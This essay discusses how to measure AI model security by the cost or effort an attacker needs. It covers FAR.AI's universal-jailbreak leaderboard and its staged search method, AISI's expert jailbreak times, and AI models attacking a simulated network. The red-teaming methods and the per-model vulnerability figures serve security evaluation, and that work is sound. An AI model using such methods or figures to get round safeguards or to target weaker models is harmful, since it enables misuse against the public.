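Reliability engineers ask how long a system runs before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, looked for an equivalent for deliberate attacks. Time is a poor choice, because a system can go for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed the attacker's effort instead, which could combine money, time, skill and experience. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the chance that a system withstands an effort of *e* is

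*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

If *R*($10,000) is 0.9, an attacker who spends $10,000 has a 10% chance of getting in. The official ratings of the time mainly recorded which safeguards a system had, so a system with a higher rating didn't necessarily resist attacks better.

Littlewood and colleagues called their proposal tentative. Attackers learn, invent attacks that nobody has listed and may tell each other what they find. A failed attack can still be worth something, since an attacker who has ruled out most of the possible passwords could sell that list to another attacker. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) followed up in *Towards operational measures of computer security* with two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

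The computer scientist Stuart Schechter later proposed using a market to measure the cost. A maker raises the reward for a new vulnerability until somebody claims it, and the final amount indicates how hard the flaw was to find. For language models, *Risk Under Pressure* proposes counting the computation an attack uses. It points out that success rates for a fixed number of queries don't account for differences in computation between attacks, which can be orders of magnitude.

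### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. The five subject areas were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

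Running every combination on all 360 requests would have been too expensive, so the testers used three stages:

1. Try the combination on 8 requests in each area, and continue in that area if it works on at least half.
2. Try it on 24 different requests from the area, and continue if it again works on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the area, and count it as universal if it works on at least 75%.

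| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The averages for Grok and Gemini are the amount spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of those found may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works, and adjusted for near-duplicates. This attacker screens each combination on 8 requests, then tests the promising ones on 103.

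The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, reports an average cost of $24 for cyber misuse of Grok 4.5. The modelled attacker would spend $206, or $954 without the screening step. Cyber was Grok's weakest area by average cost, but for the modelled attacker it was the most expensive of the four areas where Grok failed. The ranking of the AI models was the same whichever method the researchers used.

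Grok did not fail in biology, where none of the combinations was universal. The launch statement therefore wrongly claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every area tested.

### A minimum cost when no attack works

If a search finds nothing, the tester has no successes to divide the bill by. FAR.AI's solution uses the rule of three, which puts the share of working combinations below about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, when 1,000 random ones all fail. An attacker who searches the same way would then need to try at least 334 on average. The minimum average cost is

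price per request × requests per combination × 334

If each request cost 10 cents and each combination needed 103 requests, the minimum would be about $3,440.

Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. That claim is too strong, because the calculation gives a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers will spend less than the average. An attacker who needs 334 tries on average has about a 10% chance of succeeding within the first 35, at roughly a tenth of the average cost.

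The $14,200 figure may also be too high for an attacker who screens first. It is the same with and without screening, so it seems to be calculated as if nearly every combination gets the full 103 requests. If hardly any combinations got past the first 8 requests, the same formula would give about $1,100. FAR.AI's claim that costs differ by more than a hundredfold therefore needs some caution. For attackers who skip the screening, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 15 to 20 times, depending on the subject area. The true gap could be much larger because the cost for the strongest models is a minimum.

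The minimum attack cost that testing can establish also depends on the tester's budget. If the attacker tries combinations the same way the tester did, this minimum is about a third of the cost of the tester's whole search. To show that a jailbreak costs at least $1 million on average, a laboratory would have to spend about $3 million without finding one.

### What the Minimal Standard leaves out

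Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from working reliably. Timm and colleagues write that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model", whereas failing it shows that a model lacks protections its competitors already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it of the models they buy. The standard would work well as an entry condition, because a laboratory could reject weak products cheaply before paying experts to attack the rest.

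The standard excludes adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI calls dynamic. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but found them too expensive to run across so many combinations and requests. They also tested models only through direct chat, so the prices don't apply to prompt injection against an agent.

Results for GPT-5.6 show how much this exclusion can matter. Before the model's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, attacked its safeguards in several rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Even at $500 an hour, ten hours of expert work would cost $5,000, far less than FAR.AI's minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol.

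The two results are compatible. AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled their attempts, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI had also worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI tested the released model. But AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, so a buyer shouldn't take $14,200 as the minimum cost for a skilled attacker who can adapt.

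### Hours of expert work

AISI reports the time its experts need to jailbreak a model, which reflects skill that FAR.AI's random search lacks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

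| Reported | Target | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier model | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Model from six months later | 7 hours |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, for hacking advice | About 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, for cyber misuse | Often a matter of hours, with extra access |

The May figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The times don't show a clear trend because the harms and the testers' access varied. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a whole model could mislead. Developers have probably made their best-protected topics much harder to attack, but AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Seven hours of an expert's time would still count as a Basic attack under the Common Criteria.

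The number of hours an attack takes is easier to interpret than its success rate. A manager who learns that an expert needed seven hours can judge whether a criminal group would make that effort.

### Whose cost is it?

The effort needed to find an attack depends heavily on who is looking. In FAR.AI's test, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks for Grok. For Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model, so tailored combinations might succeed more often. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, yet AISI's experts found their own, often within hours.

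FAR.AI's estimates also assume that the attacker already has the software. They cover the price of requests to the model, but not the labour of building the tools or choosing the attacks. FAR.AI warns that its figures aren't market prices. A cost in dollars also depends on the developer's prices, so doubling the price per request would double the measured cost without making the model more secure. Reporting the number of requests and the hours of work as well would avoid this problem.

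Once someone has found an attack, others may be able to reuse it for free. A prompt injection that costs $14,200 to find costs $1.42 per victim if it works on 10,000 people. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some vulnerabilities allow many further breaches with little extra effort. Developers can limit the damage by blocking attacks that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks because they expected exact copies to work less well. But if criminals share an attack privately, developers can't block it until someone detects it.

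The cost of discovery and the cost of reuse should therefore be separate figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, each from 0 to 3. It also scores how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, so the same jailbreak may get a lower score as those tools improve.

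A buyer also needs to know whether the attacker could switch to another model. Someone who wants help with a weapon can give up on Fable 5 and attack Grok for $58, so the least protected capable model largely determines the cost of misuse. But a criminal who wants one company's emails has to attack the assistant that company uses. The cost of attacking a specific product is therefore more useful for assessing prompt injection than misuse, but the leaderboard doesn't measure prompt injection.

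### Falling prices

AI is also reducing the cost of some attacks. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had AI models try to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

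These prices don't apply to breaking into a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The attacks also targeted a network rather than a model's safeguards. In February 2026, however, AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems, so human expertise may not remain the limiting factor in attacks on safeguards either.

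Jailbreak times could rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours because developers released models with better safeguards. A certified product that stays the same gets no such benefit, while the tools for attacking it keep improving, so a certifier would need to allow for attacks becoming cheaper. If the cost of finding an attack halves every six months, a product that must still cost $10,000 to attack after a year must cost at least $40,000 to attack when it is certified.

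### Putting a cost in a certificate

Given these objections, a certifier can't state a permanent cost for breaking a product, but it can state one for a particular attacker on a particular date. For example, it could report that in July 2026, two experts with ordinary customer access and a $10,000 budget for requests spent 80 hours each without making the assistant leak private data. Buyers who face stronger attackers would know that the claim doesn't cover them. If someone later publishes an attack that costs nothing, the certifier can revise the figure or withdraw the certificate.

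A measured attack cost needs a date and an exact model version. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the jailbreak was addressed, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested the model two weeks later. By then, a cost measured in early June would have described a product no longer on sale.

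Newer models need new measurements too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the compromise rates in Gray Swan's December tracker, these figures don't show how much an attacker would have to spend.

A tester could report both success and effort by publishing the success rate at several levels of effort, which is the curve that Littlewood and colleagues proposed in 1993. Suppose attackers break each of two assistants in 2% of scenarios after an hour's work, but after 40 hours they have broken the first in 3% and the second in 60%. A one-hour test would rate the two as equally secure, and a buyer would need the longer test to learn that the second is much more vulnerable to a determined attacker.
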